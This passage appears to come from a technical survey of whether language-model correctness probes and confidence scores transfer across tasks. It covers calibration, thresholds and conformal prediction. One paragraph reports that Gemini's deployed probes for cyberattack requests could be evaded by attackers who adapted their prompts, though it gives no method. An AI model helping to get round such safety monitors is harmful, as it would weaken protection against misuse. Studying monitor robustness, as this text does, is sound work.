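Training the probe on several datasets together also makes accidental cues less useful. If longer answers are more likely to be correct in one dataset but less likely in another, the probe has to rely more on signals the datasets have in common. But it can still rely on an accidental cue that all the training datasets share, and joint training helps on a new task only if that task shares the remaining signal.

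Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for a "universal truthfulness hyperplane", a single flat boundary in the space of hidden states that would separate right from wrong answers on every task. Ha and Vo (2025), in *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators*, say that Liu and colleagues achieved decent generalisation by training on many datasets from different tasks and domains. Results from later studies differ on how well such joint training works.

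### Opposite results from joint training

Cho and colleagues trained a probe on TruthfulQA and tested it on SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER, a collection of factual claims. They then left out each of these three datasets in turn and trained one probe on the other two plus TruthfulQA. All the answers were supplied ones. These are the average AUROCs over the three test datasets:

| Model | Trained on TruthfulQA alone | Trained on three datasets |
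| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 0.500 | 0.503 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.501 | 0.538 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.509 | 0.561 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.621 | 0.729 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.532 | 0.848 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.648 | 0.799 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.394 | 0.806 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.660 | 0.905 |

Joint training helped all five instruction-tuned models but did little for GPT-2, an older family of small models. The gains varied by dataset. For Llama 3.2 3B, AUROC rose by 24 points on SciQ and 23 on CommonsenseQA, but the average gain of 15 points implies a slight loss on FEVER. About half of Mistral's gain comes from correcting a reversed ranking, since reversing the TruthfulQA probe's scores would have raised its average AUROC to about 0.61.

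Azizian and colleagues left out each of their seven datasets in turn and trained a logistic-regression probe on the other six. These probes did substantially worse than one trained on the left-out dataset, on every kind of task. The team then tried a mixture of 16 small neural networks, with an extra layer that weights each network's contribution for a given hidden state. If tasks need different directions, such a system could learn several and weight them differently for each task. It did no better than the linear probe trained on the same six datasets, even when the team picked its settings using results from the left-out task. But the mixture was not trained on that task, so it could not learn which of its networks suited it.

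The two studies use different baselines. Cho and colleagues compare joint training with training on TruthfulQA alone, while Azizian and colleagues compare it with training on the target dataset. A joint probe can beat one trained on TruthfulQA and still fall well short of one trained on the target dataset. This difference doesn't fully resolve the conflict, because the joint probe for Qwen2 7B did well against both baselines. Across eight models, the best scores from probes trained on the target dataset were 0.96 on SciQ, 0.89 on CommonsenseQA and 0.95 on FEVER, an average of 0.93. The joint probe scored 0.905, at most about 0.03 lower.

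The source of the answers is a more likely explanation. TruthfulQA provides both right and wrong answers to each question, so a question's topic and difficulty can't predict the label. Topic and difficulty can predict it when a model generates one answer to each question. A probe trained on six datasets of generated answers may therefore learn which kinds of question the model tends to get right in each, and those cues may not apply to the seventh dataset. A model's own mistakes may also be harder to detect than wrong answers supplied by a dataset.

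Azizian and colleagues also covered a wider range of tasks, including biology and maths. But this can't be the whole explanation, because performance also dropped on general-knowledge datasets that closely resembled ones in the training mixture. Differences between the models seem less important, since both studies used instruction-tuned models with up to 7 or 8 billion parameters and had two model families in common.

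The probes differ too. Cho and colleagues reduced each hidden state to five numbers before fitting, which limits how much the probe can rely on features specific to one dataset. Azizian and colleagues gave their linear probes the whole hidden state. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

### Joint training and the best single source

TruthfulQA may be an unusually poor dataset to train on, since Armstrong and colleagues found its direction nearly perpendicular to those of other knowledge benchmarks. Cho and colleagues improved results on CommonsenseQA by adding SciQ and FEVER to the training data, but the gain could have come from combining datasets or from including a more suitable one. Comparing joint training with training on the best single dataset would separate these explanations.

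Ha and Vo provide the numbers for this comparison. They tested Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on generated answers from three multiple-choice and three short-answer datasets. Within each format, they trained on one or two datasets and tested on another. Their probe was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and it read the hidden state at the end of the answer. The table compares AUROCs from the better single source with those from both sources together:

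| Tested on | Llama 2, better source | Llama 2, both sources | Mistral, better source | Mistral, both sources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| RACE (reading comprehension) | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| SWAG (choosing what happens next) | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| TriviaQA | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| SQuAD | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
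| Winogrande (pronoun puzzles) | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.59 |

Averaged over the 12 tests, training on both sources was 0.09 better than training on the worse one and no better than training on the better one. Joint training removed the need to know which source was more suitable, but there was no sign that it found a more general signal. A mixture of more than two datasets might do more. The labels for the short-answer datasets also came from word overlap, which Santilli and colleagues found can introduce a length cue.

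### A small subspace and its limits

The five numbers in Cho and colleagues' transfer tests come from partial least squares (PLS), which finds directions along which the hidden states vary with the labels. With two classes, the first PLS direction is the difference between the class means, computed after rescaling. Later directions improve the prediction, partly by correcting for correlated noise.

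On TruthfulQA, probes using one direction gave AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.93 across 11 models. AUROC peaked at 0.76 to 0.95 with two to eight directions, then fell as more were added. For the smallest GPT-2 model, it dropped from 0.76 with three directions to 0.62 with 32. Cho and colleagues conclude that the correctness signal has two to eight dimensions. But TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, and each extra direction makes it easier for the probe to fit noise. The peak may therefore partly reflect the size of the dataset rather than how many directions the model uses.

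Within the subspace, a simple rule performed within 0.02 AUROC of a trained linear probe. The rule scores a new answer by whether it is closer to the average right answer or the average wrong one. On the smallest GPT-2 model, 25 labelled examples gave an AUROC of 0.69, about 90% of the AUROC from the full dataset. If a general direction exists, finding it may therefore depend more on varied training data than on a large number of examples.

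Transfer failed most clearly on HaluEval, where probes trained on TruthfulQA scored 0.18 to 0.47 while a probe trained on HaluEval itself scored 0.99. The two probe directions had an absolute cosine of 0.08. Cho and colleagues interpret this to mean that HaluEval has a correctness signal, but in a different direction. However, Hussain and Kantarcioglu's wording baseline did nearly as well on HaluEval, so the score of 0.99 may have little to do with correctness. Cho and colleagues left HaluEval out of their transfer averages because its format is very different, so the range of 0.73 to 0.91 after joint training excludes their hardest case.

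They also steered Qwen2 7B along the TruthfulQA direction while it answered TruthfulQA questions. The error rate was 0.61 with the strongest push towards "wrong" and 0.52 with the strongest push towards "right". Random directions had almost no effect. They did not test whether a direction from one dataset can change answers on another.

The probes outperformed output-based measures only on misconceptions. On TruthfulQA, the probes scored 0.80 to 0.94 across four models, while three output-based measures scored 0.44 to 0.64. One was P(True), the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether an answer is correct. Another, semantic entropy, was at a disadvantage because it normally depends on the question rather than the supplied answer, so it gives right and wrong answers the same score.

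The advantage disappeared on the other datasets. For Qwen2 7B, P(True) scored 0.93 to 0.95 on SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER, while the simple distance rule scored 0.91 to 0.97. The jointly trained probe averaged 0.905 on the same three datasets after transfer. On this model, the best result from joint training was therefore slightly worse than P(True), which involves asking the model whether the answer is true and requires no training.

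### Signals with less information about the task

A hidden state contains much more information about a question's topic and format than a feature that summarises the model's behaviour in a few numbers, so it gives a probe more possible cues. Srey and colleagues compared 19 types of feature, including hidden states, attention patterns and output probabilities, on seven datasets. They used the same linear probe for each type, so differences in transfer should come mostly from the features.

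The most successful compact feature, which they call internal variance, has three parts. One is the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. The other two measure how much the hidden state changes from layer to layer. For example, circular variance is

1 − ‖(u₀ + u₁ + … + u_L) / (L + 1)‖,

where u_l is the average hidden state at layer l, scaled to length 1. The value is 0 if all the layers' averages point the same way and approaches 1 if they point in many different directions. The third part, the covariance determinant, is larger when the layers vary more independently of one another.

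The table gives AUROCs for some of the features. Scores on the training dataset are averages over five models, while the transfer scores are for Qwen3 8B only:

| Feature | Training dataset | New dataset, same answer format | New dataset, different answer format |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden state averaged over tokens and layers | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Hidden state at the last token and layer | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
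| Share of attention on the prompt | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Ten highest output probabilities | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Internal variance | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Covariance determinant alone | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

Hidden states and attention patterns did best on the training dataset and transferred well when the answer format stayed the same. When the format changed, for example from short answers to multiple choice, they lost most of their advantage over chance, while internal variance lost almost nothing. The ten highest output probabilities scored below the averaged hidden state after a change of format, although the paper also describes these probabilities as robust.

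The result for internal variance needs some caution because one of its components, the covariance determinant, was close to chance on the training datasets but did better on new ones. Srey and colleagues explain that a probe with a single input number mostly learns whether high values mean "right" or "wrong", and can easily learn this backwards from a small sample. A good transfer score may therefore come from a source dataset that happened to give the correct direction. When the team repeated the test on Gemma 3 12B, hidden states again lost much of their advantage, but the ranking of the features changed considerably.

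Using small neural networks as probes improved results for some of the weaker features on the training datasets, but generally made transfer worse. For many features, 128 to 256 labelled examples gave most of the benefit on the training dataset. More complex probes and more examples of the same task therefore seem unlikely to close the gap in performance between the training datasets and other tasks.

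Ha and Vo kept the hidden state and added "data-agnostic" features, which describe the model's output probabilities and mean the same thing on any dataset. For multiple choice, these are the probabilities of the four options, sorted from highest to lowest, and their entropy. For short answers, they are the average and maximum, across tokens, of the entropy and of the negative log-probability of the chosen token. AUROC rose in 32 of 36 transfer tests. The average gain was larger for short answers (0.06 for Llama 2 and 0.04 for Mistral) than for multiple choice (0.01 and 0.02).

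The largest gains were on TriviaQA. For Llama 2, a probe trained on SQuAD scored 0.67 on TriviaQA without the extra features and 0.78 with them, close to the 0.80 of a probe trained on TriviaQA. This fits the view that consistency transfers, since the extra features describe how concentrated the output is. But the tables don't include a probe that uses only these features, so the hidden state may have contributed little to the improved scores.

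The extra features didn't always help because the probe could still rely more on the hidden state. Ha and Vo found that the output features usually affected the predictions most. The clearest exception was Llama 2 on SWAG, where some entries of the hidden state had more influence. Keeping only the 300 entries most correlated with correctness was meant to prevent this, but it did not reliably increase the benefit of the extra features.

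### From short answers to paragraphs

Short answers are convenient for training because they are easy to grade, but people often want to check longer texts that mix right and wrong claims. For these texts, Shelmanov and colleagues introduced pretrained "uncertainty heads" in 2025. These are small networks that read a model's internal signals and can be reused on text from new domains. According to Srey and colleagues, the heads were trained and tested on similar kinds of long text. Srey and colleagues tried a larger change, training on short answers and testing on claims from longer texts.

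They trained linear probes on about 7,000 short answers from all seven datasets together. Three models then wrote about people, artworks, cities, inventions and other subjects. One language model split the texts into single factual claims, and another judged whether each was true. For comparison, the team trained probes on 256 claims from a set of biographies. The table gives average AUROCs over eight other sets of texts:

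| Model | Hidden state, trained on short answers | Internal variance, trained on short answers | Hidden state, trained on biographies | Output entropy, no training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.66 |

Internal variance remained somewhat informative in two of the three models, but it did no better than output entropy, which is one of its three components. Joint training on seven datasets therefore added little to a signal available without labels. The performance of internal variance also varied by subject. For Qwen3 8B, it scored 0.78 on claims about films but 0.59 on claims about events.

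Srey and colleagues also tested whether the probe has to be applied to the model that wrote the text. They gave Qwen3 8B's claims to the smaller Qwen3 4B, and a probe trained on Qwen3 4B's internal variance scored 0.69, slightly better than the probe on Qwen3 8B. For claims written by Gemma 3 12B, the Qwen3 4B probe scored 0.63, compared with 0.59 using Gemma's own internal variance. These probes therefore can't be detecting information that only the writing model has about itself. They may partly measure how surprising a claim is to any language model that reads it.

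### Directions built from words for doubt

The approaches above learn from examples of right and wrong answers. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) instead builds uncertainty directions from the meanings of words, without correctness labels, so the directions can't pick up cues from a training dataset.

The method starts with published lists of 61 words for doubt and 348 for certainty. A separate language model sorts the words into four categories: ambiguity, incompleteness, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. For instance, "contradictory" and "inconclusive" fall under conflicting evidence, and their opposites include "conclusive" and "substantiated".

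The next step is to find each word's direction in the hidden states. The team measures how a small change at a chosen layer affects the model's final layer, averaged over many ordinary texts. From this they can work out which change would make the model most inclined to produce a given word, either immediately or later. For each category, they average the directions of the doubt words to get μ⁺ and those of the certainty words to get μ⁻. The category's direction is

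b = (μ⁺ − μ⁻) / ‖μ⁺ − μ⁻‖.

Subtracting removes what the two sets of words have in common. The team then adjusts the four directions to make them perpendicular.

To score an answer, they read the hidden state at the marker that ends the model's reasoning and measure how far it lies along each direction. They scale these four numbers to a vector a of length 1 and compute

A = √(Σ log²(1 + e^(2a_c))),

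where the sum runs over the four categories c. If all four entries of a are 0.5, A is about 2.63, and if all four are −0.5, it is about 0.63. Because of the exponential, a strongly negative value in one category can't cancel a positive value in another. The final uncertainty score is A multiplied by the average entropy of the next-token probabilities during the reasoning.

Braun and colleagues tested the score on Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5 27B and Magistral Small 1.1, all of which reason before they answer. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, Omni-MATH (olympiad problems), SuperGPQA (graduate-level exam questions) and TriviaQA. For comparison, they trained several kinds of probe on 256 answers from one benchmark, used another 256 to choose the settings, and applied the probes unchanged to the other three.

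Wrong answers tended to follow longer reasoning on all four benchmarks, so length alone was a good predictor of errors. To control for it, the team sorted each benchmark's answers into ten groups by length, computed the AUROC within each group and averaged the results. The table gives the ordinary AUROC first and the length-controlled one second:

| Score | Gemma 4 | Qwen3.5 | Magistral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
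| Linear probe, same benchmark | 0.810 / 0.771 | 0.792 / 0.756 | 0.754 / 0.720 |
| Linear probe, other benchmarks | 0.649 / 0.591 | 0.659 / 0.616 | 0.616 / 0.635 |
| Mean difference, other benchmarks | 0.731 / 0.673 | 0.687 / 0.631 | 0.686 / 0.624 |
| Response length | 0.701 / 0.521 | 0.677 / 0.527 | 0.678 / 0.523 |
| Output entropy | 0.683 / 0.661 | 0.728 / 0.689 | 0.608 / 0.626 |
| U-Space score | 0.732 / 0.684 | 0.743 / 0.710 | 0.657 / 0.683 |

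The linear probes lost 13 to 16 points on average when the benchmark changed, and then did worse than response length. The drop varied widely between pairs of benchmarks. On Gemma 4, a linear probe trained on the exam questions in SuperGPQA scored 0.836 on the olympiad maths in Omni-MATH, almost the same as a probe trained on Omni-MATH itself. It scored only 0.490 on TriviaQA, so the signal shared by the exam questions and olympiad maths was apparently of no use for trivia.

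Some of the successful transfers depended on answer length. A Gemma 4 probe trained on TriviaQA scored 0.711 on MMLU-Pro, but only 0.461 when the team compared answers of similar length. Without this control, the result would have looked like evidence that trivia and harder exam questions share a confidence signal.

The mean difference was the most stable direction learned from labels. It lost only 1.4 to 4.1 points on new benchmarks, while the linear and neural-network probes lost 9.8 to 22.1. Feature-Gaps, which compares hidden states after an honest and a dishonest instruction, lost 3.4 to 10.5 points. (The paper's text gives a maximum of 8.0, but its table shows 10.5 for Magistral.) A mean is much easier to estimate from only 256 examples than thousands of separate weights are, and it doesn't depend on how noise is correlated in one benchmark. But the length control lowered the mean difference's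 transfer scores by about 6 points in every model, so part of its stability probably came from a cue that all four benchmarks share.

Among the methods that don't train on the test benchmark, the U-Space score had the best length-controlled AUROC in every model. It beat output entropy, one of its two factors, by about 2 points for Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 and 6 for Magistral. The word directions therefore add some information to the output probabilities, but not much. Without the length control, response length alone did better than the U-Space score on Magistral.

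Two checks make it unlikely that the directions simply detect hedging or long reasoning. About 77% of Gemma 4's reasoning texts contained none of the doubt words, and the score worked just as well on those, with a length-controlled AUROC of 0.686. The team also inserted up to 20,000 tokens of counting into the reasoning for 24 easy questions, keeping the answers fixed. This changed A only modestly but moved average entropy towards the low value typical of counting. The final score includes average entropy, so long stretches of irrelevant text could still affect it.

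Braun and colleagues could also make a model hesitate on simple questions by steering it along these directions.

### Model size and instruction tuning

Cho and colleagues' results can't show whether joint training works only in larger models, because all their models with fewer than 1 billion parameters were base models, without instruction tuning, and all the larger ones were instruction-tuned. GPT-2's size, lack of instruction tuning or age could each explain why it gained so little. It may also have had less signal to find. Across the eight models, the lowest scores from probes trained on the test dataset itself were 0.63 on SciQ and 0.61 on CommonsenseQA. If those scores came from GPT-2, even a perfect method of transfer would have had little effect.

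Among the tuned models, size predicted performance poorly. After joint training, Qwen2 1.5B reached 0.848, more than Llama 3.2 3B or Mistral 7B. Ha and Vo tested two models with about the same number of parameters, but single-source probes averaged 0.67 on new datasets for Mistral 7B and 0.59 for the older Llama 2 7B. Part of that difference also appeared on the training datasets, where the averages were 0.81 and 0.77.

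Comparing one model before and after tuning is a better test, and Cohen and colleagues found that transfer improved. It did not improve enough to make probes general, since joint training still failed on the instruction-tuned models that Azizian and colleagues tested. Braun and colleagues included two models with 27 and 31 billion parameters and extensive training in reasoning, and fitted linear probes lost as much on them as on Magistral, or slightly more.

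## What limited transfer means for a single confidence score

Training on several datasets and using more compact features improved transfer, but neither produced a score that worked equally well on every task. Suppose a program nevertheless uses one direction to score all of a model's answers and sends the low-scoring ones to a person for checking. It can fail in three ways:

- Poor ranking: on some tasks, wrong answers score about as high as right ones, as when trivia directions fell close to chance on GSM8K.
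- A shifted scale: right answers score above wrong ones within each task, but all the scores on one task are higher than those on another.
- Silence on confident errors: the score catches many mistakes but misses those where the model strongly favours the wrong answer.

If a confidence score ranks answers poorly on a new task, a different direction or feature is needed. If only the score's scale has shifted, a new threshold is enough. Detecting confident errors may require evidence from outside the model.

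### A threshold that stops working

Suppose that on task A, right answers score around +1 and wrong ones around −1, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The program flags every score below 0. On task B, every score is 1.5 higher:

| | Task A | Task B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average score of right answers | +1 | +2.5 |
| Average score of wrong answers | −1 | +0.5 |
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 |
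| Errors flagged | 84% | 31% |
| Right answers flagged | 16% | 1% |

The program misses more than two thirds of the errors on task B. It also flags few answers there, which could make the model appear to be doing well. If the scores on B were 1.5 lower instead, the program would catch 99% of the errors but also flag 69% of the right answers. Moving the threshold to 1.5 would restore the original performance on B, but only if the program could identify which task it was scoring.

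Converting scores to probabilities has the same problem. If half the answers to each task are right, an answer with a score of s on task A has a σ(2s) chance of being right. Applied to task B, this formula gives an answer with a score of 1.5 a 95% chance of being right, when the real figure is 50%.

A change in the error rate also makes the probabilities wrong, even if the scores of right answers and of wrong answers are distributed as before. Suppose only 10% of the answers to task A are wrong, instead of half. Among 1,000 answers, the program now flags 84 wrong ones and 143 right ones. Answers with a score of 0 are now right 90% of the time, but the old formula still gives them a 50% chance of being right.

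### Scores that shift between real datasets

Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, found that the scale of a confidence score shifted between two sets of clinical cases. The score comes from the model's output probabilities, not from a hidden-state probe. They give the model part of a patient's record and have it choose between "A" (answer now) and "S" (seek more information), and the score is the probability of A relative to S. They then fine-tune the model so that this probability matches the share of ten sampled answers that are correct.

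They tested transfer with Qwen3.5-9B. In the MIMIC cases, which come from real emergency admissions, the model chooses among four abdominal diseases and is right 81% of the time on average. In the exam-style MedQA cases, it names the diagnosis itself and is right 50% of the time. The Brier scores below compare confidence with the success rate over ten answers, and lower is better:

| Confidence score | MedQA AUROC | MedQA Brier | MIMIC AUROC | MIMIC Brier |
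| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 0.746 | 0.268 | 0.689 | 0.124 |
| No training, rescaled with labels from the same dataset | 0.746 | 0.134 | 0.689 | 0.110 |
| Trained on the other dataset | 0.779 | 0.189 | 0.746 | 0.167 |
| Trained on the same dataset | 0.815 | 0.107 | 0.819 | 0.098 |

Training on one dataset and testing on the other gave almost half the AUROC gain of training and testing on the same dataset. However, the transferred confidence stayed close to the success rate of the training dataset, so it was too high on MedQA and too low on MIMIC. On MIMIC, its Brier score was worse than without training. Simply rescaling the untrained confidence gave better Brier scores than transfer on both datasets, although its ranking was worse. The change of task was fairly mild, since both datasets require a diagnosis and present the cases in the same layout.

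*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) reports a related problem with linear probes. Its probe reads the hidden states of a separate "observer" model as that model processes a source text, a question and another model's response. The probe predicts whether the response contains anything the source doesn't support, so it doesn't measure the confidence of the model that wrote the response.

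Across the RAGTruth test set, 34.9% of responses had unsupported content. At that rate, the probes' ECE was 0.07 to 0.09, and the default threshold of 0.5 gave nearly the best possible F1. Within individual tasks, ECE reached as high as 0.121. On responses from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, only about 10% of which had unsupported content, F1 for the largest observer fell from 0.763 to about 0.40, although AUROC was still 0.81 and 0.82.

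F1 depends on how common errors are, so its fall doesn't prove that the scores shifted. Even if task A's scores didn't shift, F1 would drop from 0.79 to 0.51 if the error rate fell from 34.9% to 10%. Rathmayr and colleagues also gave the two classes equal total weight in training, which tends to make a probe overestimate the risk where errors are rare. Their calibration figures are better evidence about the scale.

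*HalluScan* (2026) shows how misleading F1 can be. The error rate was 93% on its scientific questions and 2.5% on its common-sense ones. Thresholds chosen on high-error subjects had an F1 of 0.82 to 0.85 on other high-error subjects but 0.06 on common sense. Flagging every answer would give an F1 of 0.96 on the scientific questions and 0.05 on the common-sense ones, so these results are weak evidence about the detection methods.

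Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by giving right and wrong answers equal weight. *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) used it to test confidence scores computed from a model's outputs. The study chose a threshold on one question-answering dataset and applied it unchanged to three others, with 96 transfers per method. The best method averaged 69% and semantic entropy averaged 64%, where chance is 50%. The best method's average ranged from 62% to 75% across dataset pairs, so thresholds for output-based scores still need to be checked on new data.

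### Errors that no threshold catches

Changing the threshold does little to separate confident, association-driven errors from correct answers. Cheang and colleagues varied the threshold of a detector trained on Llama's hidden states. At 0.1, it caught 70% of these errors but flagged 42% of correct answers. At 0.9, it caught 43% and flagged 23%. A detector for errors without a strong association caught more than 83% of them at 0.9 and flagged less than 4% of correct answers.

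Even a well-calibrated score can't separate right answers from wrong ones that have the same score. If 95 of 100 answers with the same high score are right, a calibrated score gives each of them a 95% chance of being right, including the five that are wrong. Finding those five requires other information, such as the results of a search for the relevant fact.

### Recalibration and its label cost

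The cheapest repair is to keep the probe and rescale its scores. Platt scaling replaces a probability p with

σ(a · logit(p) + b), where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)).

As long as a is positive, the order of the answers and the AUROC stay the same. In the example, a = 1 and b = −3 would correct the probabilities on task B. Temperature scaling only divides logit(p) by a constant. It can make scores more or less extreme but always leaves 0.5 unchanged, so it couldn't correct this shift.

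Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested recalibration on 13 language models that judge another model's answer by stating the probability that it is right. They ran 1,176 transfers among eight kinds of task, including maths, code and summaries. Temperature scaling fitted to 16 labelled answers from the new task did harm at a rate of 0.09, compared with 0.34 for Platt scaling fitted to a different task. Each of these transfers had only 24 test answers, so individual results are noisy.

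Unlabelled data can't replace those 16 labels unless we assume something about the new task. Two tasks could have identical inputs and scores, with 75% of the answers right in one and 25% in the other. Without labels, any method has to give the same probabilities for both. A constant probability of 0.5 is off by 0.25 on each task, and any other constant is further off on one of them. Afrin and Shihab prove that no method without labels can guarantee an error below 0.25.

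They also tested whether a difference in accuracy between two tasks predicts poor calibration. The correlation was only 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval that included zero, and it fell to 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers. Similar accuracy on two tasks is therefore not enough reason to reuse a calibrated score.

A program needs more labels when errors are rarer. With eight right and eight wrong answers from task B, the midpoint between their average scores has a standard error of 0.25. A threshold off by this much would still catch 77% to 89% of errors. But if only 10% of answers are wrong, a random sample of 16 will contain one or two errors on average, which is too few to estimate the average score of wrong answers.

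### New probes, output scores and abstention

Where the ranking is poor, recalibration doesn't help. A new probe needs perhaps a few hundred labels, since Srey and colleagues got most of the benefit with 128 to 256. Those labels should match the intended use. Rathmayr and colleagues got better results by training on 15,090 labelled responses to source texts than on up to 428,619 question-answering examples without source texts. The advantage was 0.08 to 0.21 AUROC even after they removed the largest other difference between the probes.

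A system could also keep one probe per task and choose among them automatically. Recognising the task is probably the easier part, because hidden states from different tasks often form separate clusters. But every task needs its own set of labels, and the system can compare the probes' scores only after calibrating them. A request to summarise a report and add up its figures would belong to two tasks, and a new kind of request would have no suitable probe.

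Output probabilities take almost no extra work to collect, so they should be the first baseline. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that output confidence had a higher AUC than hidden-state probes in every model tested with more than 410 million parameters, although the probes could flag a question before the model began to answer. Probes did better when Rathmayr and colleagues asked each observer directly whether a response was unsupported. The probability of "Yes" had an AUROC of 0.42 to 0.73, compared with 0.88 to 0.89 for the probes. However, they tried only one prompt, and the probes had an advantage because they were trained on the same dataset.

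Output scores can also be calibrated without correct answers, but this isn't guaranteed to work in general. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) achieved an ECE of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities, when the calibration and test questions were in different languages. But a variant that relied on token probabilities did worse than the uncorrected probabilities when the maths dataset changed. Methods that rely on agreement between answers are also vulnerable to errors the model makes consistently.

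Finally, the system can abstain when an input looks unlike the probe's training data. This loses some correct answers, because the model may do well on tasks that are unfamiliar to the probe. Abstaining only when the score is near the threshold loses fewer correct answers, but it does little to prevent errors when the scale of the scores shifts between tasks. Suppose the program in the example sends answers with scores between −1 and 1 to a person and accepts any answer with a higher score. It would accept 2% of the errors on task A but 31% of those on task B.

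### A guarantee that depends on familiar data

Azizian and colleagues tried to make transferred probes safer with conformal prediction, a method for choosing thresholds that limit the error rate. They aimed to accept at most 30% of the wrong answers on a held-out dataset, using probes trained on all their other datasets.

In the standard method, a separate calibration set supplies the scores of n wrong answers, in order from lowest to highest. The threshold τ is the score at position 0.7(n + 1), rounded up. With 99 wrong answers, this is the 70th score, so 29 are higher. The guarantee is

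P(score > τ | the answer is wrong) ≤ 0.3.

This holds on average if new wrong answers are exchangeable with those in the calibration set, meaning that their order carries no information. A new task can break this assumption. In the earlier example, a threshold calibrated to accept 30% of wrong answers on task A would accept 84% of the wrong answers on task B.

Azizian and colleagues therefore also tried a multi-task version designed to allow for differences between tasks. These are the results on the left-out datasets:

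| Method | Wrong answers accepted, average | Wrong answers accepted, 80th percentile | Right answers accepted, average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default threshold | 34% | 69% | 52% |
| Standard conformal prediction | 25% | 47% | 56% |
| Multi-task conformal prediction | 9% | 23% | 24% |

Standard conformal prediction met the 30% target on average but missed it badly on some datasets. The multi-task version was much safer, but it rejected about three quarters of the right answers and accepted fewer than half as many of them as the standard version did. If half of all answers were right, these averages imply that about 73% of the answers it accepted would be right, a small gain over 69% for the standard version.

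The multi-task guarantee also depends on a representative sample of tasks. To get enough tasks, the team split its datasets into random groups of 1,000 examples. Two groups from the same dataset differ much less than trivia and algebra do, so they give little information about how far scores might shift on a new kind of task.

According to the paper, conformal prediction assumes that the probe ranks answers reliably across tasks. The guarantee doesn't strictly require this, since accepting 30% of answers at random would also meet the target. But a program needs good ranking to accept many right answers while staying within the limit.

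### Probes in live systems

Google DeepMind has deployed probes in public versions of Gemini, but these probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks, not wrong answers. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that existing types of probe trained on short prompts failed to generalise to long ones. A new probe design helped with prompt length, but broad generalisation also required varied training data. The probes still gave little protection against attackers who adapted their prompts to evade them.

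The team tested only on data that differed from both the training data and the data used to set thresholds. They also tried a system with two thresholds, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies those that score between the thresholds. Sending about 8% of cases to the larger model gave a lower error rate than either method alone, though the error bars were wide. A similar system could work for uncertain answers if the probe's scores didn't shift on new tasks.

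Running a probe in a live system is becoming easier. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library that runs probes while a model is serving users and can stop a response partway through. The library includes no trained probes, so developers have to supply their own and find out where those probes work.

### A minimum test for a general signal

Before calling a confidence signal general, researchers should at least:

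1. Test it on kinds of task left out of training. A probe trained on trivia should face maths, code or questions about a supplied text, as well as more trivia.
2. Choose the layer, token position and threshold without labels from the new task. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, the choice of layer changed whether two of the six models met the rule for separate signals.
3. Compare answers of similar length. When Rathmayr and colleagues did this, their best probe's AUROC fell only from 0.894 to 0.881, so length explained little of its success.
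4. Report AUROC and calibration for each task separately, along with the share of errors caught at a fixed threshold. Combining tasks can hide problems or create them. It raised the AUROC of the same probe from an average of 0.859 within tasks to 0.894, because some tasks had many more errors than others. A shifted scale can have the opposite effect.
5. Compare the signal with output probabilities on the same answers.

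*Grounding Probes* meets several of these requirements on RAGTruth, including choosing the layer from training data alone. In its transfer tests on HaluEval, AUROC was 0.84 to 0.94 for question answering, but only 0.68 to 0.80 for dialogue and 0.64 to 0.70 for summaries. The paper reports no calibration figures for these tests and describes the default threshold as even less reliable there. Anyone using the probe on dialogue would still need labelled examples to set a threshold.
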